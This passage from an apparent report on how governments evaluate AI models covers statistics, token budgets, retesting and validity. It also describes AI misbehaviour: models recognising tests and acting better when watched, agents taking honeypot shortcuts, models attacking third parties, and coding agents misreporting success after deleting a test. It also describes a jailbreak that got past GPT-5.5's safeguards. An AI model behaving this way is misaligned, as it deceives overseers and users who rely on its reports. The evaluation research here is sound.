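| 100 tasks, once each | 100 | 9 points |
| 400 tasks, once each | 400 | 4.5 points |
| 40 tasks, ten times each, correlation 0.5 | 400 | 10.5 points |
| 40 tasks, ten times each, always the same outcome | 400 | 14 points |

The larger margins apply when testers want to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. If they care only about one particular range, they are right to repeat it, but ten attempts still give only a rough estimate. Mythos completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. In a published paper, NIST urges evaluators to state which statistical model they use. This matters because the same 400 runs can have a margin of 4.5 points or 14, depending on that choice.

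### Cheap tests can miss what a model can do

Stopping agents too early can make a test result badly wrong, even if testers calculate the margin of error correctly. AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* examined how scores change with the number of tokens an agent may use. The cyber part covered ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model tried each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models also tried The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens.

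The transcripts show when each success came, so AISI could use one long run to calculate the score under any lower token limit. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

AISI expressed the difference as a change in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it solves 80 per cent of the time. For the newest models in the study, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 per cent faster at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A government that saw only the results at the lower limit would have underestimated both the danger and how quickly it was growing.

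Even the 14 hours may be too low. McFadyen and colleagues, who published the technical details, found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the horizon depends on estimates of how long people would take, and the results varied a lot between tasks. Extra tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. AISI thinks they help most where an agent can check its own work, as it can when it writes code or tries out an attack.

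CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro and the models it was compared with only 1 million tokens per cyber task. CAISI and AISI count tokens differently, so their limits are not directly comparable, but CAISI's test may well have understated what all these models can do. A higher limit might also change the eight-month gap between DeepSeek and the American models.

### Telling the developer and the government

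The developer should see the results while it can still act on them. If they arrive the day before launch, it probably has time to adjust a filter but not to retrain the model. The developer may point out that the testers used a wrong setting or that a tool did not work with its model. The testers should then check this themselves, and the developer should not be able to edit the conclusions.

Urgent findings should not wait for the full report. In the July 2026 incident, AISI stopped its test on 28 July and, according to OpenAI, reported the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol to the company on 3 August. AISI needed some time to establish what had happened, but a developer whose model is attacking third parties would want a short warning on the first day.

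The advice to government can be much shorter than the technical report. Ministers need to know what the model could do, for whom, how sure the testers are, and what people should do now. AISI's publication on Mythos recommended security updates, strong access controls and proper logs, and pointed organisations to the National Cyber Security Centre. It also said that the simulated networks had no defenders. A rushed summary could easily leave that out, and a minister might then tell Parliament that the model can break into any company.

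### Thirty days and a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluation body wants to run a cyber test on a model. It has four testers, $20,000 for tokens, and access to the model for the full 30 days that the American executive order allows.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The plan below uses $60 per attempt, partly because a new model may be more expensive.

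| Days | Work | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Check the connection, reproduce a known score, practise elicitation | $500 |
| 4–6 | Try 100 tasks once each, with up to 2.5 million tokens | $300 |
| 7–14 | Try the 50 unsolved tasks four more times each, with up to 50 million tokens | $12,000 |
| 7–14 | Try one range ten times, with up to 100 million tokens | $1,200 |
| 7–21 | Read the transcripts and repeat faulty runs | $2,000 |
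| 22–25 | Discuss the results with the developer | – |
| 26–30 | Advise the government, retest if the model has changed | $4,000 |

Four people would need about 11 working days to read the 310 transcripts at an hour each, which is half the working days available. Staff time limits a test of this size more than computing does.

The team could save most of the $12,000 by leaving out the long attempts, but it might then badly underestimate what the model can do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. A thousand runs at the lower limit would measure the 5 per cent very precisely but miss the improvement. If the team had only $5,000, it should pick 10 of the 50 unsolved tasks at random and attempt each four times at the high limit, for at most $2,400. The resulting estimate would have a wide margin of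 error but would be more useful than a precise one at the low limit.

Because only unsolved tasks get extra attempts in this plan, the team should report how many tasks the model solved at least once, and at which limit. It should not combine all attempts into one success rate.

Much longer tasks would cost far more. AISI found that work which would take a person a week can take an agent billions of tokens. At the same prices, one attempt with a billion tokens would cost up to $1,200, and ten attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost up to $240,000. AISI is trying to predict the results of long runs from cheaper ones, but until that works, a small body should leave these tasks to larger partners. It should also prepare its tasks, baselines and test software before the 30 days begin, since it will have no time to do so later.

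### If the developer changes the model after the test

Developers often continue training a model until shortly before release, so testers may receive a checkpoint, a version saved during training. AISI's April results for Mythos came from one checkpoint. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier one (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never done, in three of ten attempts.

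The improvement from three to six could be due to chance. Two equally capable versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons, and testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to detect a real difference of that size reliably. The result on Cooling Tower matters more, because anyone who concluded in April that Mythos could not carry out this attack would have been wrong about the version AISI tested in May. The April version might also have succeeded with more attempts.

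Testers need to know what the developer changed to judge whether old results still hold. If the developer only added a filter, results from tests without safeguards remain valid, but the tests of the safeguards have to be repeated. If it trained the model further, any result could have changed. The developer should provide a list of changes and a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. With a closed model, testers have to trust the developer's fingerprint, though they can repeat some standard questions and look for unexpected differences in the answers.

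A finding that a model can do something dangerous usually still holds after more training. This is not guaranteed, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks. A finding that a model cannot do something is much less reliable, because a small improvement may overturn it.

The best tasks for a quick retest are those the first version solved only sometimes and the easiest ones it never solved, because an improvement would probably show there first. Testers should choose these tasks before the new version arrives. If the new version completes a dangerous task that the first version always failed, the earlier conclusion no longer holds and the related tests need repeating. If little changes, testers can keep their earlier results and mention the small retest.

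If a retrained model arrives on day 29, there is no time even for that. The report should then name the version tested and state that nobody has tested the one going on sale. The government should treat it as unknown whether the new version has dangerous abilities that the old one lacked.

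## Why laboratory results can mislead about real use

An evaluation body can test a model correctly and still give ministers the wrong idea of what will happen after release. A score measures how the model did on a particular set of tasks and conditions, which differ from those in real use. For instance, a surgery's booking assistant may score 95 per cent on messages from invented patients, but a father typing in his daughter's symptoms at midnight will write differently, and the assistant may handle his message less well.

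### What changes after the test

The table compares a simple benchmark for the booking assistant with its use at the surgery.

| What changes | In the benchmark | At the surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | Testers write mostly clear requests | Patients send many vague ones, such as a request to "come tomorrow instead" with no name |
| Tools and filters | The model works alone or with a fake calendar | The supplier's instructions, a live calendar and a filter all affect the reply |
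| People | Testers know what the assistant can do | Patients may be ill, in a hurry or writing in a second language |
| Stakes | A mistake costs a point | A mistake may delay treatment |
| Length of use | One message or a short task | Some conversations last for days, and the service runs for years |
| Systems that react | Nothing responds to the assistant | Receptionists move appointments while it is working, and fraudsters learn what gets past it |

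Higher stakes matter partly because they change how people behave. A volunteer with an invented fever may accept the first answer, while a frightened parent may ask again in different words, or give up and drive to the hospital. Laboratory tests can also overstate or understate a risk when they leave out how people react. A company's security team may stop an attack that would have succeeded on a test range without defenders. But a fraudster whose first message fails will try another, and a test that uses a fixed list of messages misses those further attempts.

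The effect of the mix of inputs is easy to calculate. In an invented example, the assistant deals correctly with 98 per cent of clear requests and 70 per cent of vague ones. If 90 per cent of the testers' messages are clear and 10 per cent are vague, its overall score is

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 ≈ 95 per cent

If only 40 per cent of real patients' messages are clear and 60 per cent are vague, the score becomes

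0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 70 ≈ 81 per cent

The assistant is no worse than before, but it now fails in about 19 per cent of cases instead of 5. If a supplier published the two success rates separately, each surgery that knew roughly how its patients write could work out its own failure rate.

Testers can also miss a failure because it is rare. Suppose the assistant reveals one patient's appointment to another in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. Testers who run 1,000 conversations have about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing the failure. But if patients across the country have a million conversations a day with the assistant, it will reveal about 100 appointments every day. The testers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, assuming their conversations resemble the real ones.

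Longer use gives an agent more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and improve its monitoring, and restored limited access. OpenAI had missed these failures even though it knew the model well and had designed the tests itself, so an outside evaluator with a few weeks of access should expect to miss such failures too.

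### Does the test measure what it claims to?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. External validity is the degree to which its result holds with other people, inputs and conditions. A multiple-choice quiz about appointment types would have poor construct validity as a test of booking, because the assistant could pass it without using a calendar. A trial with real bookings at one London surgery would measure booking well, but the result might not hold in a Welsh town where many patients write in Welsh.

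Researchers can check construct validity by comparing benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of mathematical reasoning should give similar results if they all measure the same ability, which is called convergent validity. Their scores should also follow those of unrelated tests less closely, which is called discriminant validity. If a mathematics benchmark agreed as well with a history benchmark as with other mathematics benchmarks, the two might mainly be measuring how well a model follows instructions.

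A valid test can later become invalid. BrowseComp is a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 in some cases recognised the benchmark and obtained its answers. Its correct answers to those questions showed considerable skill of a kind that interests security testers. They did not show that the model could do the search, which is what a librarian would need to know before using it to find an old newspaper article.

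Weak construct validity seems to be common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and its scoring method. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Another 28.5 per cent used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe.

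Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they set out to measure, but Bean and colleagues considered almost half of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. Just 31.2 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is probably the most useful check for predicting what happens in real use.

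Even the source of the questions can distort a score. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. An engineer using the model to check a bridge will rarely have such convenient numbers.

The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and stops at 2024, so it does not cover most of the tests that evaluation bodies now use. Its exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, but the share of complete real-world tasks would have to be very wrong to change the overall conclusion. Constructed tasks can also be good ones. For example, AISI's simulated company networks are preferable to testing on a real company.

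For some uses, people don't agree on what a correct answer is. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) discusses police forces that use general-purpose AI for jobs such as summarising intelligence. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because it leaves out a crucial fact. The paper also cites an experiment in which code that passed automatic tests was often still unfit for use, even though success should be easy to check in programming.

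Relins and Birks conclude that findings about general-purpose AI transfer poorly from one setting to another. Facial recognition is different because every police force that uses it gives it much the same task. The conclusion seems right for a chatbot that officers may use for anything. It is less convincing if a force limits the chatbot to one job, with fixed instructions, and has experienced officers judge a sample of its work. That force would at least know how well the chatbot did the job, though a neighbouring force with different paperwork might have to repeat the check.

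### The Oxford study of medical advice

Researchers led from the University of Oxford ran an experiment comparing what models could do alone with what people achieved with their help. They published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The comparison matters in practice because, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, health authorities are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients, and a strategy paper from Britain's National Health Service describes a possible "new gateway to the healthcare system".

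The study had 1,298 participants, all UK adults, and used ten medical scenarios designed by doctors. Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* says that three groups got help from a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a fourth, the control group, used whatever sources they would normally turn to. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random so that AI enthusiasts would not all end up with a chatbot. They also registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis later.

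Models of this kind get near-perfect results in tests of medical knowledge, but ordinary people using them did far worse than the models did alone. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither high benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly people would do. The finding about simulated patients matters to evaluators because using them is an obvious way to make a test more realistic without recruiting anyone.

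To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia, participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information themselves. Thirty conversations are too few to establish how often each problem occurs, but the problems help explain the gap. An exam question contains all the facts needed for the answer, whereas a patient has to decide which facts to mention. The father at the surgery may describe his daughter's fever in detail but leave out her stiff neck because he doesn't know that it matters.

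The researchers concluded that the models were not ready for direct patient care, which is reasonable for those models used in that way. But the participants were working through scenarios and were not ill. A real patient can feel where it hurts and might describe it better than someone who has read about it, or might be in too much pain to type. The study's external validity is therefore also limited, although it tested the models in conditions much closer to real use.

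All three models date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. Better medical knowledge alone would probably not close the gap, since the old models already did well on their own. But a newer model might ask better follow-up questions and bring up the stiff neck when the father does not. Measuring the gap for a 2026 assistant would require repeating the experiment with that assistant and real people.

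### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If the model then acts differently than it would in real use, a result can be misleading even when the tasks are realistic and the statistics are correct.

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published new findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, alongside a technical report. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

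The 96 per cent figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test. It does not show how often the model concluded that it was, whether it behaved differently as a result, or how often it considers the same question in ordinary use. But AISI can no longer assume that the model mistook the test for ordinary work. If Mythos 5.2 behaved well, it may have done so because it suspected a test.

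OpenAI researchers found that another model could usually tell standard safety tests from real conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. When they asked it directly whether it was in a test, it said yes for 98.9 to 100 per cent of the standard tests but only 5.4 per cent of the real conversations. They also found reasoning about the developer's oversight, which they call metagaming, in up to 76 per cent of standard tests and 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

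Even at 5.4 per cent, the model would label 54,000 of every million real conversations as tests if asked. A model that is less careful when it treats the people involved as simulated could then harm a real person. Something similar may have happened in AISI's July incident, when Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that tests by Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Evaluators therefore cannot avoid the problem by choosing another developer's model.

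### Does the suspicion change what the model does?

Models' awareness that they are being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). AISI has the same difficulty with its own work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The team also studied whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use, and warned that this ability makes it harder to tell whether the results are valid.

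Anthropic has tried to measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports little about the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because an evaluator can't correct a result without knowing whether the model called off an attack or merely phrased a reply more politely.

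In a November experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that the model is not supposed to take. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when peralice added one line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

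On this evidence, awareness makes a model look better than it is. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did exploit flaws in a different kind of task, where nobody had planted them as a trap. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The big drop comes from a single task, which peralice chose because the effect was likely to be easiest to see there.

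Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the purpose of the test.

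Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. One possible explanation is that an agent that thinks the testers want to see persistence will ignore a warning it would have obeyed in real use.

This may also reconcile the two experiments, because peralice's added line told Fable 5.2 both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. A model that correctly guesses a test's purpose can give the testers what they want, but a wrong guess may make it look worse than it is. If so, the 96 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 matters less than what the model thought the test was for.

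Järviniemi and colleagues advise that bad behaviour should still count when a model has identified a situation as a possible test, but such behaviour is weaker evidence of how often it will occur in use. Good behaviour is even weaker evidence if the model has identified what the testers are looking for, because it can then give the answer they prefer.

### Errors in both directions

Some laboratory tests make AI look more dangerous than it is in real use. AISI's July test, for example, ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release, such as Fable 5, so an ordinary customer would get less help with an attack than the test suggests.

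OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much a model's test results can differ from what ordinary users can do with it. AISI found it about as good at cyber attacks as Anthropic's Mythos model, or slightly worse. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, but OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards meant to refuse worrying cyber requests from normal users. After six hours of expert work, however, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past safeguards on many different requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argued that outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards were good enough. The capability score was therefore a poor guide to what a casual user could do with GPT-5.5, though perhaps a fairly good one for a criminal willing to spend time getting past the safeguards.

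Honeypots also exaggerate how often misbehaviour happens, because the testers put a temptation into every run. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misreported success in around 2 per cent. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. The 2 per cent can't be compared directly with Fable 5.2's 34 per cent, because the models and the misbehaviour were different. Even so, 2 per cent amounts to roughly 170 sessions in which a programmer could have relied on a false report.

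Weak elicitation makes a test understate what a model can do, and the error can grow after the test. A criminal group has no deadline and can keep improving its set-up for months after the evaluators have moved on to the next model.

Even in real use, cautious users can hide a risk by catching mistakes, so a low number of incidents in a closely supervised trial partly reflects the supervision. In the first weeks, the surgery's receptionists may check every booking and correct mistakes before patients notice. The practice manager sees no complaints and concludes that the assistant is reliable. By the following winter, the receptionists trust the assistant and have stopped checking, so the same error rate leads to missed appointments.

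These errors do not reliably cancel out. A cyber test without safeguards and with poor elicitation might overstate the danger from ordinary customers while understating the danger from experts. Ministers need to know which group a score applies to, because they might respond to one danger with better filters and to the other with urgent repairs to hospital networks.

### Where a benchmark is still the better tool

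Benchmarks are usually better than data from real use for comparing models, because every model gets the same tasks. In real use, people may give the stronger model harder work. A company might use a cheap model for routine letters and an expensive one for contracts, and then find that the expensive model makes more mistakes. Testing both models on the same letters and contracts would show which is better at each. OpenAI also says that traditional tests allow controlled comparisons, but warns that they can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy for a model to recognise as tests.

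Benchmarks also help testers find rare failures, if they know where to look. A random sample of conversations would have to be very large to reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000. OpenAI acknowledges that its method of replaying real conversations represents only risks that are common enough in current use. Suppose the booking assistant mixes up patients only when two of them share a surname and a date of birth. A tester who suspects this can write 1,000 conversations about such pairs and will probably find the failure within minutes. The targeted test still can't show how often the failure will happen, because that depends on how many such pairs of patients the surgery has.

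Some abilities, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, have to be tested in a laboratory because it would be too dangerous to wait and see whether users succeed. For these abilities, it helps that the test favours the model more than ordinary use does. If a model fails even with its safeguards off, expert help and plenty of computing time, an untrained person using the public version will probably fail too. This reasoning holds only if the testers elicited the model's abilities well and the model did not deliberately underperform.

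A benchmark is also quick to repeat. If the supplier changes the booking assistant's instructions, it can rerun its test messages the same day to see whether anything that used to work has broken. A new study with hundreds of patients would take months, and the supplier would have changed the instructions again by then. To catch such failures, the test messages don't have to represent all patients, as long as they cover the functions that must not break.

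OpenAI still uses fixed tests for known risks, even though it has enormous records of real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) puts these tests alongside monitoring and adversarial audits, and discusses two problems with them. Results may not hold outside the test (external validity), and models may recognize that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). Public evaluators depend on fixed tests even more, because companies usually cannot share users' private conversations with outsiders.

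## Ways of testing close to real use

To find out what happens in use, evaluators can give volunteers a task, imitate real users, test a finished application on its operator's own records, or watch ordinary people try it. Later they can supervise a limited release and keep checking once everyone has the product. The methods further down this table come closer to real use, and a mistake during one of them is more likely to hurt somebody.

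| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it produces | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study | Volunteers, a task with a clear result, a comparison group | The difference AI makes to people's success | Weeks or months, often more than 100 volunteers | Invented task, unusual volunteers |
| Replayed or imitated conversations | Old conversations, or descriptions of likely users | Failure rates on realistic messages | Computing, and people to check a sample | Nobody reacts as a real user would |
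| Test of the finished application | The whole application, the operator's records, specialists | Errors in the answer and in the steps before it | Often 50 to 100 working hours | Good test data is scarce |
| Field test | Ordinary people and a protected test version | What people ask for and how well it serves them | Recruitment and expert reading | Little is at stake for the testers |
| Staged release | A live application, a few real users, staff who can step in | Results under real conditions | Months of supervision | Supervision hides errors |
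| Monitoring | Logs, complaints, a regular sample for review | Changes over time | Permanent staff | Errors reach people before anyone counts them |

### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers randomly choose which volunteers get an AI system. All the volunteers do the same task, and a scorer then marks the results without knowing who had the AI. To study weapons risks, researchers choose harmless tasks that need skills similar to those used in weapons work.

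*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of this kind from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five practical tasks that together made up a longer procedure. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use language models. Four people with the models completed the core procedure (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent).

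The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with the models and 55.3 per cent without, though even this could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

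The main result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the share of finishers. Volunteers with the models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so evaluators planning a similar trial should score those steps as well as the end result.

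The models in the trial are also well over a year old, and today's are much stronger. Repeating the trial would take another summer in a laboratory, and developers would release several more models in that time. Evaluators can't run an uplift study for every release, so they need these studies mainly to check whether quicker tests give broadly correct results.

### Replayed and imitated conversations

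To replay a conversation, the evaluator removes the names, deletes the assistant's last answer, and has the new version of the assistant write a replacement. OpenAI does this with its own users' conversations. A public body usually cannot do this itself, but it could ask the supplier of the surgery's booking assistant to run the replay and share the scores and a few anonymised examples.

The method can test only one reply at a time. If the new version asks the father whether his daughter's neck is stiff, the old conversation contains no answer, because the old version never asked. To continue the conversation, an evaluator needs either a real person or a model that simulates one.

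Changi Airport in Singapore tested its virtual concierge, a chatbot for travellers, by imitating its users. The testing company Guardrails AI worked with airport staff to describe typical users, then used people and language models to turn these descriptions into many questions. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2025), the non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology authority that organised the test, the company was looking for invented facts, toxic content and refusals of harmless questions. Another company, Resaro, took 100 ordinary queries to an assistant for money-laundering investigators and introduced errors, for instance by deleting values or inserting wrong numbers. This is an inexpensive way to test how typing errors affect the assistant.

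Imitation is good at finding faults but bad at estimating how often they will occur, as the simulated patients in the Oxford study of medical advice showed. Testers can also get the numbers wrong. In a guest article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent attempts is only

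1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The company would need about 92,000 prompts for 99.99 per cent confidence. An airport that relied on the smaller number could miss the failure more than a third of the time.

### Testing the finished application

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot is the best-documented public attempt to test applications instead of models. In February 2025 it began matching 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. Nearly all the applications were already in use, some by a limited group of people, and 12 had a person checking the output.

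The organisation that ran the application decided which risks mattered. A Malaysian customer service supplier worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities, and a recruitment company worried about unfair bias. Most organisations wanted to know whether answers were wrong or incomplete. Ready-made benchmarks could not measure this, because no benchmark covers, for example, a bank's internal documents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute similarly treats benchmarks only as a starting point.

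Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 tests. Changi General Hospital had old patient records, but staff had to annotate them before a program could use them. Many of the tests took the two sides 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and most used only a few hundred test cases. By the rule of three, 300 test cases without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 1 per cent, which is acceptable for drafting emails but perhaps not for a hospital.

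The hospital's application reads medical reports and recommends when a patient should return for checks. The testing firm SoftServe first compared its final output with a doctor's. It then added separate comparisons for the facts the model extracted and for the recommendation that follows from those facts under the official guidelines. An otherwise perfect summary may be useless if the model counts two polyps in a colonoscopy report that lists three. The extra tests let the hospital see whether the reading or the recommendation went wrong. AI Verify Foundation also suggests sending low-confidence cases to a person, though busy specialists were already hard to reach for the tests.

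The organisers did not ask to see any test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it meant the pilot produced evidence about how to test applications and almost none about how reliable the applications were. A government that pays for such a scheme could reasonably ask for anonymous failure rates in return.

Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent scheme in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation (2026) reports that the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026.

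In one of the newer cases, a medical school wanted to test a voicebot that plays a patient so that students can practise talking to patients. *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes how testers from Knovel Engineering asked it the same 29 questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice, in English and Chinese. The voicebot reacted the same way to all three voices, a serious limitation in a tool meant to teach empathy. After the school made some changes, the testers reran the old tests and found that the voicebot resisted manipulation better but that its handling of the two languages had become less stable. The testers spent 30 days on the case, and the school spent about a week.

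In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing firms, and several firms from the sandbox have shown interest. Accreditation would help a small hospital choose a competent tester, but it would not show whether the hospital's application works.

From August 2025, Singapore worked with Google to test AI agents inside government, in software quality assurance, AI safety and social assistance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) reports strong potential, along with risks in oversight, cyber security and privacy.

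Since 2023, the EU and its member states have funded four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million. For example, a company can try a weeding robot in a real field before selling it to farmers. The facilities supply equipment and expertise but cannot approve or ban products.

NIST's draft *TEVV-Athlon* framework, open for comment until October 2026, sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to build tests for their own purposes, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

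### Field tests with ordinary people

In a field test, people use an application for an ordinary purpose while researchers record the conversations, then ask the users about them. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that such tests are less vulnerable to leaked answers than benchmarks are, because no developer can anticipate what thousands of people will type.

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme (ARIA) put the same applications through model testing, red teaming and field testing. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). The applications planned journeys, suggested meals, or described television series without giving away the plot. In model testing, an engineer sent fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people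 used it to plan a trip or a dinner of their own.

These harmless tasks stand in for more serious ones, which lets members of the public take part safely. An application that reveals who dies in the last episode has failed to protect information, and the same weakness might expose medical records. But nobody has shown that an application that protects plot details will also protect medical records.

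Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe an online contest to recruit red teamers. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. The 30 with the highest scores qualified for an event in October 2024, where red teamers attacked products from four companies. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises bring in norms and experiences that a company's own team lacks. That seems right, although people who enter a contest to break chatbots are probably not typical users.

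*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for three of the applications, based on 196 conversations and on questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. The maximum score is 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not work as intended. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
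|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts made the meal planner look less reliable than the television guide, but field testers had more trouble with the television guide. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users of the meal planner may have missed faults that experts noticed, that the model coped badly with single scripted messages, or that the script did not resemble real use. The script supports the last two explanations, because it consisted of eight messages about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, several of them worded as replies to an earlier answer.

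NIST used the highest of the three scores as the overall result, so the meal planner's 6.30 came from those eight messages. Taking the maximum is cautious, but here it meant that the smallest and least realistic test determined the result, so readers learn more from seeing all three scores.

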